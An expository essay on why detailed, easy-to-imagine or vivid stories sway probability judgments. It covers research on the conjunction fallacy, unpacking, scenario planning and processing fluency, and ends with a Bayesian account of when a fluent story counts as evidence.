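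The next day the students imagined half of the events three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all the events once more and rated how plausible each was, from 1 to 5. Pleasant events averaged 2.47 if the students had imagined them once that day and 2.81 if they had imagined them four times. Unpleasant events averaged 2.27 and 2.77. Neutral events averaged 2.66 and 2.79, a difference that could be chance. A follow-up with 22 people, in *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, found a similar rise across all events, from 2.60 to 2.93.

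Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility rather than likelihood because events this specific are so unlikely that the ratings might all have been near the bottom of the scale. Their results are therefore weak evidence about probability judgments.

It is also unclear whether ease of imagining caused the rise in plausibility. Plausibility tended to rise more for students whose events became easier to imagine (a correlation of 0.42), but also for those whose events became more detailed (0.38) or more emotionally arousing (0.59). Thirty students are too few to separate these influences, and the researchers did not ask them to add detail or emotion, so any of the three could be a side effect of another.

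De Brigard and colleagues (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, found a different effect of repetition when people imagined how past events in their own lives could have turned out otherwise. Imagining these alternatives repeatedly made them easier to picture, but people rated them as less plausible. This suggests that ease alone does not make a story plausible.

Sherman and colleagues had participants read about a disease they might catch, with symptoms that were either easy to imagine, such as muscle aches, or hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. People who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than people who only read about them. Imagining the hard symptoms had the opposite effect. Since each comparison group read the same description, the symptoms alone can't explain these differences. This is the best evidence in these experiments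 that ease matters as well as content. Schwarz and colleagues similarly found that people felt less assertive after struggling to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness, but studies with large samples have since cast doubt on that finding.

Imagining an event sometimes has no effect. In *A Terrible Future*, people who imagined terrorist attacks abroad did not rate the risk of terrorism higher than a control group did. One explanation the researchers offer is that people already have clear pictures of terrorist attacks from the news, so a few minutes of imagining adds little. *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, which is about people's own goals, also reports results that do not fit the earlier findings. The researchers suggest that participants had often imagined achieving these goals before the study. If so, the effect should be smaller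 the more often people have already pictured an event.

Health messages give mixed results too. Sparks, Harris and Raats (2003, *Imagining and explaining hypothetical scenarios*) ran two postal experiments, with 334 and 328 people, asking recipients to imagine and explain either developing heart disease or eating less fat. The scenarios were more successful at changing expectations about diet than about heart disease. This may be partly because people control what they eat. Someone who imagines cooking differently may make a plan and carry it out, in which case the higher estimate is correct. The same could be true of giving blood or subscribing to cable television, but imagining a Carter victory could not make Carter win.

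### The same evidence in a different order

Evidence can make a story easy to construct even when nobody asks people to imagine anything. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors build a story from the evidence, then choose the verdict that fits it best. Building the story takes work, because several witnesses each describe parts of the events, often out of order.

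In an earlier study, people tended to "recognise" sentences from the story that supported their verdict, even sentences that they had never heard. But they might have chosen the verdict first and constructed the story to justify it. To find out, the researchers varied how easy each side's story was to construct. A group of 130 students acted as jurors and listened to a summary of a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence. It had 50 sentences of evidence from the prosecution and then 50 from the defence. For each side, the sentences followed either the order in which the events had happened (story order) or the order in which the witnesses had testified (witness order). The percentages who chose "guilty" were:

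| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same evidence, yet the guilty verdicts ranged from 31% to 78%. With about 32 students in each group, the difference between 59% and 63% could easily be chance, but the gap between 31% and 78% is far too large to be. In a later experiment, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easily people could construct a story. Verdicts changed but memory for the evidence did not, so the students were not just forgetting the side that was harder to follow.

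The 47-point difference is in the share of students who voted guilty, not in each student's estimate of how likely guilt was. If jurors vote guilty when they think guilt is at least 80% likely, and their estimates are spread evenly between 70% and 90%, half of them will vote guilty. If a clearer story raises every estimate by 5 points, three-quarters will. A modest shift in estimated probability can therefore produce a large shift in decisions when many people are close to the threshold.

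The students were most confident when both sides' evidence came in story order, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and their theory implies that a juror who can construct two coherent stories should be less sure which is true. The result would be worrying if it held generally, because people would become more confident after hearing two good stories that cannot both be right.

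A weak rival story can also be worse than none. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which a weak defence story led to more guilty verdicts than no defence story. Jurors who hear an unconvincing story may conclude that no better one exists. The result fits the baseball experiment, in which explaining a Marlins victory left people nearly as confident in the Expos.

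In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington give another reason the fit between evidence and story can mislead. Many jurors picture a kidnapping as someone taking a child and sending a ransom note, and they are less likely to convict when a case meets the legal definition but looks different. Jurors also pay more attention to whether a story is consistent and plausible than to whether the witnesses behind it are credible. These conclusions come mainly from experiments on criminal trials, and the researchers had not studied cases that arouse strong prejudice or emotion.

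### Vividness

A vivid description is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. A flood warning could give the number of houses at risk or, more vividly, describe a family's kitchen under a metre of water. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information influences people more than dull, abstract information.

Experiments have given less support than one might expect to the idea that vividness makes a message more persuasive. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and called the effect "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments from before and after that review, with 7,575 participants, and found somewhat larger effects, small to medium in size. Vivid messages improved people's attitudes to what the message recommended by 0.31 of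 a standard deviation and their intention to act on it by 0.39.

The true averages may be smaller, because Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported no significant effect without giving the figures needed to calculate its size. The results also varied widely. In four of their own experiments, the effects on attitude were 0.54, 0.54, 0.45 and −0.02, and the last came from the largest sample, 142 students.

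None of these figures measures probability, because Blondé and Girandola included only experiments that measured attitudes or intentions. A smoker might resolve to quit after seeing a photograph of a diseased lung without changing their estimate of the risk of cancer. So a vivid story about AI causing a recession could make people want the government to act without making them think a recession is more likely, and this meta-analysis can't show whether it would do both.

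Vividness might affect judgments through memory. If people remember vivid information better, it will come to mind more easily when they judge frequency or probability, as famous names did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The evidence is divided. Blondé and Girandola cite a study in which vividness made no difference at first but affected judgments after a delay, as one would expect if people had forgotten the duller information. In another study, photographs affected both memory and judgments, but the researchers found no statistical link between the two.

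A long and dramatic story can also fail to persuade. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports an experiment in which people watched fiction about the American government murdering people who know its secrets and hiding alien technology. The fiction did not persuade them to believe in conspiracies.

People may believe in the power of vividness partly because vivid messages seem persuasive. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, although the vivid messages changed their attitudes no more than the dull ones did.

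## Why added detail makes a story more convincing and less probable

A vivid account of a flood can describe exactly the same event as a dull one. But a teller who adds that an earthquake caused the flood makes a further claim, which may be false. This detail can make the story more convincing because it explains how the flood came about, but it cannot make the story more probable.

### The conjunction rule

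By the *conjunction rule*, two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. Let A be an earthquake and B a flood. The proof takes two lines:

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A)

P(B without A) ≥ 0, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The first line holds because every flood comes either with an earthquake or without one, and the second because no probability is below 0. The proof holds whether or not earthquakes cause floods. Suppose a region has a 5% chance of a severe flood this year, and 20% of such floods follow earthquakes. The chance of an earthquake and a flood is then 1%. If the governor would resign after 30% of those disasters, the chance of all three events is 0.3%.

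People often judge a story to be more probable when it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

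They then tried several ways of making the rule easier to see:

| Task | People | Share who favoured "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" as the alternative | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
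| Rate each statement, after several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

Even explaining the rule did not persuade most students. Of 58 who read an argument based on the rule and an argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, 65% found the second more convincing. Doctors also broke the rule in their own field. When they judged which symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lung was likely to have, and in similar cases, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

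### A cause for the event

Linda's story has no plot, since feminism does not make anyone a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman also tested stories in which the added detail explains the outcome. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

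The forecasters therefore gave the less probable event more than three times the probability. In a similar test, students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption with a dramatic rise in oil prices as the added cause (0.22% without the cause, 0.36% with it). Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people who imagine such a fall think of higher prices anyway.

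Two further tests show that the link between the details matters. Of 115 students asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired his heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the same error. Each fact was as likely as before, but the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

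In the other test, students read about Mr. P., a businessman who had a conviction for smuggling and was under police investigation. In one group, 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% in another group, which considered whether he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The version with the motive is less probable because he could have killed the employee for another reason, such as revenge. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to make an act seem more probable when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people unprompted.

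No individual forecaster in Istanbul broke the conjunction rule, because each saw only one version. Someone who had not thought of an invasion of Poland could sincerely answer 0.14% for the suspension, and might have given a higher figure after thinking of it. The result can reasonably be read as a failure of imagination rather than logic. This reading makes it more worrying in practice, because people who order a forecast also see only one version. A client who received the scenario with the invasion would have got a much higher number for a less probable event, with nothing to compare it with.

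### Is it a mistake?

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this effect to *representativeness*, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it matches one's picture of a person or situation. Linda matches the picture of a feminist, so adding feminism to a statement about her improves the match. One group ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, another ranked them by how closely Linda resembled the typical case, and the correlation between the average ranks was 0.98. For stories with a cause, they suggest that people first notice how strongly the cause would lead to the effect. An invasion of Poland might well have led to a break in relations, and this impression raises people's estimate that both events would happen.

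Some critics think people understood the question differently. A student who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" might take the shorter statement to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and it would then be sensible to rate the longer one as more probable. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of their doctors how they had understood a symptom listed alone, 60 said the patient could have other symptoms too. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* also points out that the Istanbul forecasters who judged the suspension alone could not have read it as "suspension but no invasion", because they never saw the invasion mentioned.

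Another possibility is that people take "probable" to mean something like "a good fit". A student told Tversky and Kahneman, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, two of the researchers who challenged the letter experiment, attribute much of the effect to the word's several meanings. This is a fair point about everyday English, where a "probable" explanation is often just a good one.

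In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins recounts Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when researchers ask for frequencies instead of probabilities. The evidence for this comes mainly from questions about numbers of people. Tversky and Kahneman had found part of this effect themselves. They asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the men who met both conditions. The share dropped to 25% when the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11% when students also first estimated how many men were over 55.

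A change of wording can remove most of the error. But the word "probable" can't be the whole explanation, because it appears in neither version of the heart attack question. Picturing 100 men probably makes it easier to see that the men who meet both conditions are among those who have had heart attacks.

People also make this error when they are betting money and don't have to interpret the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked students to choose a sequence that would win them $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence is the better bet because it turns up whenever the longer one does. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, which has a larger share of green and so looks more typical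 of a mostly green die.

### Evidence for a claim and the probability of the claim

A subtler defence starts from the description of Linda being evidence that she is a feminist. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 women of Linda's age are bank tellers, and that 2 of those are active feminists. Among 1,000 women who also fit the description, suppose that only 10 are bank tellers but 8 of them are active feminists. The description then makes "feminist bank teller" four times as probable and "bank teller" half as probable. Someone who is asked which statement the description supports should therefore choose "feminist bank teller", even though "bank teller" is still more probable, at 10 in 1,000 compared with 8.

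According to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018), a 2013 study by Tentori and colleagues separated how strongly evidence supports a claim from how probable the claim is, and found that support predicted the error better. People may therefore be good at noticing which claim the evidence favours, and wrong only in reporting this as a probability. This defence does not work for every case, because some questions supply no evidence for the outcomes to explain. In 1980, for example, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon. If Borg reached the 1981 final, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set.

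Maguire and colleagues argue that the conjunction rule does not apply to most everyday situations. In their view, probability theory suits dice and lotteries, where everyone has the same information and the result teaches nobody anything about how the game works, but we do learn from real events. If Linda turns out to be a bank teller, we may decide that we had misjudged her. If she turns out to be a feminist bank teller, we can keep our picture of her. They propose that people judge likelihood by how little an outcome would surprise them, and they prove that this measure does not obey the conjunction rule. For example, six coin tosses that give four heads and then two tails are less surprising than four tosses that all give heads, even though the six-toss sequence is less probable (1 in 64, compared with 1 in 16).

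To test the idea, 191 computer science students were each given one of two versions of the Linda problem. In a version close to the original, 64% chose the feminist bank teller. In the other, programmers searched a social media database for single women called Linda, aged 31, with a philosophy degree and a high IQ, and the search happened to return one record. Only 39% of the students given this version thought the record was more likely to list a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Some of that 39% explained that they had looked for the closest match to the person behind the record.

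The experiment supports the view that people see the original question as one about understanding a person. But the database version also turned the two facts into entries in a record, which may simply have made it easier to see that one answer contained the other, as with the 100 men.

The theoretical claim is weaker. The two-line proof of the conjunction rule does not assume that events are independent, that everyone knows the same things or that nobody will learn anything new. Someone who knows very little about Linda and updates by Bayes' rule as information arrives will still never have reason to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Maguire and colleagues have shown that surprise follows different rules from probability, but Tversky and Kahneman had already accepted this. They noted that it is more surprising for a champion to lose the first set than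 to lose the first set and then win the match, and that it would be absurd to bet as if the second were more likely.

Maguire and colleagues accept that a bet on two things together never pays out more often than a bet on one of them, but they argue that people don't bet when others may know more than they do. Investors make such bets daily, though, and Tversky and Kahneman's students were willing to say which bet on Linda they preferred. The die problem is harder for Maguire and colleagues to explain, because nothing about the die is hidden and most students still chose the longer sequence.

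The dispute matters less to someone who needs a probability. An insurer setting a flood premium, or a government deciding how much to spend on flood preparation, needs to know how often floods will happen. An estimate of how well a flood fits a story will be wrong for that purpose, even if the person who gave it reasoned correctly.

### Listing the ways an event could happen

In the examples so far, the teller adds a detail with "and", which makes the event narrower. A teller can also list the ways an event could happen, joined by "or". "An accident" and "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, so they have the same probability. Replacing an event with such a list is called *unpacking*.

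Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, or support, and

judged probability = support for the description ÷ (support for the description + support for its alternative)

Suppose that "my flight will be late" has a support of 3 in a traveller's mind and "my flight will be on time" has 7. The traveller then puts the chance of a delay at 30%. If the question mentions bad weather, a missing crew, a technical fault or some other cause, the support for a delay might rise to 5, which raises the estimate to 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%, although the traveller has learned nothing about the flight. Unpacking the alternative lowers the estimate. This fits the baseball experiment, in which people gave the Expos a lower chance if they had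 also explained a believable rival's victory.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two further conditions. They gave those three conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Their average estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list.

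In a second test, 52 doctors read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each doctor judged the probability of just one outcome, and the averages were:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so the average estimates should total 100%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die there, the two averages totaled 99%. A doctor who thinks about one of four outcomes tends to neglect the three that the question leaves out, whereas with only two outcomes, the alternative is as specific as the outcome itself.

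Unpacking can be helpful. A doctor who had forgotten about appendicitis should raise the probability of "something else" after seeing it on the list. But no doctor could have forgotten that a patient might live between one and ten years, so in the heart attack case the extra probability came only from attention. Unpacking can also affect medical decisions. When Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to medical students, 20% recommended a brain scan if the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did if it also listed four other conditions.

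### Tetlock's scenario exercises

If one detailed story makes its ending seem too probable, a natural remedy is to write several stories with different endings. Companies pay scenario consultants to help them do this. According to Econlib (2006), the consultants ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures than usual, and the clients then write full stories about what could bring each one about. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had spent years collecting political experts' forecasts and checking them against events, tried the remedy on experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

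The exercise led the experts to give the alternative futures probabilities that added up to more than 1. The problem was worst for the open-minded experts, whom Tetlock had otherwise found to be the better forecasters. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists this as the danger of open-mindedness. Such experts can presumably see how almost any future might come about, so each story persuades them a little.

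Suppose an expert gives three possible election results probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After writing a story for each, the expert raises them to 60%, 45% and 35%, a total of 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100% but doesn't fully undo the effect of the stories, because the estimates are now about 43%, 32% and 25%, closer together than before. That would be an improvement only if the expert had been overconfident at the start.

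This is consistent with the baseball experiment, in which people gave a probability for one team and treated a rival's victory as a reason to lower it. Tetlock's experts gave a probability for every possible future in turn, each with its own detailed story.

### When more detail lowers the estimate

Listing possibilities can also make an event seem less likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Across the questions, the average estimate was 56.2% when the question named no example and about the same, 57.3%, when it named a typical one ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"). The average fell to 44.6% when the question named an untypical example ("horses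 or some other types of pets").

If people added up support, an extra possibility could never reduce the total. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average instead. It is hard to believe that Sarah hates horses, so including horses lowers the average. They expect averaging when people judge by resemblance, as with Sarah, and adding when people think about frequencies or reasons. Idson, Krantz and colleagues also found both kinds of result in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, with estimates that add up to too much in some cases and too little in others.

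Numbers can have a similar effect. Karmarkar and Kupor reported in 2022 that, in thirteen experiments, people who learned the low probabilities of the separate pathways to an outcome gave a lower estimate for the outcome as a whole. The manager of the hospital with thirty unrelated ways to lose power may read "1%" thirty times and conclude that a power cut is very unlikely, when its probability is about 26%. Averaging the probabilities would produce the same mistake, since the average is still 1%.

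These findings suggest the following pattern, although nobody has tested all the cases against one another:

| What the teller adds | Expected effect on the estimate | Correct effect |
|---|---|---|
| A believable cause or motive, joined with "and" | Up | Down, or none |
| Believable ways it could happen that people had overlooked, joined with "or" | Up | None, unless the list reminds people of something relevant |
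| Typical examples that people already had in mind | Little or none | None |
| Untypical or far-fetched examples | Down | None |
| Separate pathways, each with its low probability | Down | Depends on their total |

Someone who wants an event to seem likely would therefore do best to describe a few believable ways it could happen and leave out the numbers. People usually write scenarios this way.

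### Storylines in climate planning

To project how much the climate will warm, researchers need to estimate how much carbon dioxide people will emit over the coming century. For its 2000 *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote four storylines about population, the economy and technology. Its researchers ran the storylines through six computer models to produce 40 scenarios. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios or favor any of them.

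The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had urged the scenario writers to include probabilities. Otherwise, he argued, policy analysts would have to work out their own, and they knew less than the scenario writers did. In 2008, Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith made a broader criticism. They argued that the more detail a storyline has, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder they find it to think of other routes to the same outcome. Storylines would then narrow people's view of the future, although they were meant to widen it. Morgan repeats the argument in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future* (2010).

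The argument rests on general research about judgment, including Tversky and Kahneman's, rather than on an experiment with climate planners. But the Istanbul study involved professional forecasters, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. Morgan also quotes Larry Gregory, a supporter of scenarios, who lists among their advantages that they can "enhance a person's or group's expectancies that an event will occur". Gregory considered this effect useful for getting people to accept a forecast, but Morgan is worried by it.

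Much of the detail had no practical use either. According to Morgan, most climate modellers needed only a set of plausible emissions paths, and almost nobody used the rest of the storylines. Morgan therefore welcomed the later move to simpler pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations, but complained that people were already attaching details to those.

Schneider's request also has a mathematical problem. A scenario that gives an exact emissions figure for every year is one path through a continuous range of possibilities, and the probability that the world will follow it exactly is zero. Only a range, such as emissions between two given levels in 2050, can have a probability above zero. So the useful question is how likely the future is to be roughly like the scenario, and someone has to decide what counts as "roughly".

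As an alternative to storylines, Morgan recommends *bounding analysis*. Planners choose the quantity they care about, list every development that could make it high or low, and have critics revise the lists repeatedly. Vanessa Schweizer, Morgan's doctoral student, did this for American electricity demand in 2050. Schweizer started with economic growth of 1.8% a year at the low end and 3.3% at the high end, which would make the economy about 2 or 3.7 times as large after 40 years. Schweizer then estimated how much electricity each dollar of output would need and added rough allowances for electric vehicles, air conditioning, desalination and other developments.

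The method makes planners look for several routes in both directions, so no single story dominates. But it still relies on what they can think of, and it produces a range without a probability, so a user can't tell whether demand has a 5% or a 30% chance of falling outside it.

Defenders of storylines value them as aids to thinking and planning rather than as evidence of probability. Van Vuuren et al. (2008) argue that a storyline ties a scenario's assumptions together and makes modellers and users think more creatively about how the world could develop. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argued in 2024 that narratives can help organisations plan because they make an uncertain future more tangible than numbers do. Its example is a story about changing rainfall, which planners can test with ordinary flood models to see what would happen to the local river.

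For a test like that, the story needs only to be possible. A hospital can learn whether its generators would survive a flood by considering one that will probably never happen. But to decide how much to spend on moving the generators, it needs to know how likely such floods are. Morgan gives the example of a port operator about to build piers two metres above the water. It hardly matters to the operator whether the best estimate of sea level rise is 0.3 or 0.5 metres, but the operator would want to know if several experts saw more than a 5% chance of a rise large enough to make the piers useless. A storyline about a submerged port might prompt the operator to ask the experts, but the operator could not learn the probability from it.

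## When a fluent story is evidence

Several psychologists have argued that the ease of telling a story is a reasonable guide to how probable it is. The port operator's case doesn't rule this out, even though the operator could not learn from a storyline how likely the sea was to submerge the piers.

### The case for relying on ease

People find common things easy to process because they encounter them often, so something that comes easily to mind is probably common. A doctor in a region with malaria sees the disease every week, thinks of it at once when a patient has a fever, and is usually right to do so.

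Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) add that people rely on fluency so often that the habit is unlikely to have evolved if it generally misled them. This is weak support because they assume that ease is generally a valid source of information. The habit could also survive because it works for everyday matters, even if it fails for events decades away.

Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, timed how quickly students recognised the names of American cities, German companies, music artists, athletes and billionaires. They then took pairs of names that a student had recognised at noticeably different speeds, and checked whether the name recognised faster belonged to the larger city, the richer person and so on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Speed was right 66% of the time for cities and 58% for companies and music artists, with athletes and billionaires in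 between.

The researchers also counted how often each name appeared in a large archive of German print. Larger cities appeared more often, and students tended to recognise more frequently printed names faster. For companies and music artists, size and sales were less closely related to mentions in print, and recognition speed was a poorer guide to them.

If someone starts with no idea which of two cities is larger, a 66% success rate moves the odds from 1:1 to 66:34, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. For companies the ratio is about 1.4. Hertwig and colleagues remark that one would "hesitate to go mushroom picking with such accuracy". Recognising a name is much simpler than constructing a story, and city size is not the probability of an event. Still, the result shows that ease of recognition can carry information about the world, and that the amount depends on how faithfully people's surroundings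 reflect the world.

### What people meet and what happens

People learn about most events from others, who don't report them in proportion to their frequency. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, the ratio was more than 18,000.

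Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, which is why it makes no headlines. Many people know someone who had a heart attack, so the news is not their only source of examples. When people know a danger only from the news, how easily they can think of examples may depend more on what editors choose to cover than on the risk.

The argument that a fluent story is evidence of probability doesn't apply to events that have never happened. Most people can picture an alien invasion in detail because they have seen films about one.

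### Other sources of ease

Repetition makes things easier to process. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes experiments in which a word slowly emerged from a pattern that hid it. People identified the word sooner if they had seen it earlier.

To infer frequency from ease, we also need to know how often ease has some other cause. Rhyme is one such cause. People found "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", which means the same. Legibility is another. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which people read statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. They judged the black ones true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones at chance level. Earlier exposure is a third. Hertwig and colleagues had 50 students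 count the syllables in the names of some cities. When the students later chose the larger of two cities, 55% of the time they picked the one whose syllables they had counted. According to Reber and Unkelbach, people seem unable to tell these sources of ease apart.

Belief can also make a statement feel easy. *Truth feels easy*, a set of five experiments with 712 people, found that participants read statements they knew to be true more easily than ones they knew to be false. When they didn't know whether a statement was true, its truth made no difference. A reader who already expects a recession may therefore find a story about one easier to follow. If they then treat that ease as further evidence for a recession, they count the same belief twice.

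People can learn to treat ease as a sign that something is false, as readers of murder mysteries do when they learn to distrust the obvious suspect. In a 2007 study by Unkelbach, some participants were trained on statements where every easily legible one was false and every hard-to-read one was true. Afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. The reversal carried over to repetition, so they took familiar statements to be false. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports the view that how people interpret ease depends on the environment in which they learned it.

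### Where most of what one meets is true

Reber and Unkelbach worked out when people are justified in believing a statement because it feels fluent. They considered only statements a person has encountered before, and assumed that true and false ones become equally fluent with repetition. Fluency then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't distinguish true statements from false ones. The probability that a fluent statement is true is the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If that share is above 50%, someone who trusts fluent statements will be right more often than not.

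In one experiment, people judged about 60% of the statements they had seen before to be true. If 90% of such statements are true, people judge 58% of them correctly (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If only 30% were true, they would judge 46% correctly, less than the 50% they would get by tossing a coin.

A reviewer of the paper considered all possible statements, heard or unheard, and supposed that 1 in 1,000 is true, and that a third of the true statements are fluent but only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones. Fluency is then very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 333. But a fluent statement is still probably false, because the odds that it is true rise only from 1:999 to about 1:3, a probability of one in four.

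Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that most of what people hear is true. Speakers generally say what they believe. A fact such as the height of the Great Pyramid also has one true value and countless false ones, so people should hear the true value more often than any single false one, unless a particular false one has become established. They name advertising and political campaigns as exceptions, where people repeat claims because repetition persuades.

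It is reasonable to expect true factual claims to be repeated more often than false ones, but this rarely holds for detailed stories about the future. Nobody can yet look up the unemployment rate for June 2028 as they can the height of a pyramid, so there is no reason to expect the correct figure to be repeated more often. If a reader has met ten detailed, mutually incompatible stories about that month, at least nine are false, however fluent they are.

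### The likelihood ratio of a story

A fluent story about a future event is evidence for the event if the teller is more likely to produce one when the event is going to happen than when it isn't. Suppose an official thinks a bridge has a 10% chance of failing within five years, and asks an engineer who has inspected it to describe how it might fail. This engineer produces a fluent story 80% of the time when a bridge is going to fail and 40% of the time when it isn't, so the likelihood ratio of a fluent story is 80% ÷ 40% = 2. By Bayes' rule, hearing a fluent story raises the odds of failure from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

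The official then asks a novelist the same question. The novelist produces a fluent story 95% of the time when a bridge is going to fail and 93% of the time when it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.02.

| Teller | Fluent story if the bridge will fail | Fluent story if it won't | Estimate after a fluent story | Estimate after no fluent story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80% | 40% | 18.2% | 3.6% |
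| Novelist | 95% | 93% | 10.2% | 7.4% |

The novelist's story is probably the better read, but it is almost worthless as evidence, because the novelist would nearly always have come up with one, even if the bridge were safe. If the engineer can't describe a convincing way for the bridge to fail, that is evidence too, and the estimate should drop to under 4%.

When an engineer finds it easy to tell a story about a bridge failing, that ease can be evidence that the bridge will fail, because the corroded bolts that make failure likely also make the story easy to tell. If the teller knows nothing about the bolts, the ease of the story depends only on skill and isn't evidence of failure.

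The percentages here are invented. *Probabilities and Just-So Stories* (2025), a philosophical blog post, objects that people dress up plausible stories as Bayesian arguments by adding made-up numbers, and argues that anyone who uses a number has to justify it. In principle, someone could do this for an engineer with a long career by going through old inspection reports and counting how often the engineer described a convincing failure for bridges that later failed and for bridges that didn't. Nobody can make such a count for an event without precedent.

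Even without exact figures, we can limit how much a fluent story should raise an estimate. A teller can't succeed more than 100% of the time when the event is coming, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the teller's success rate when it isn't. If that rate is at least 93%, the ratio is at most 1.08, and an estimate of 10% can rise to 10.7% at most. The official therefore needs to know only that the novelist can nearly always write a fluent story, whether or not the event is coming. The same limit applies to a language model that can write one on request.

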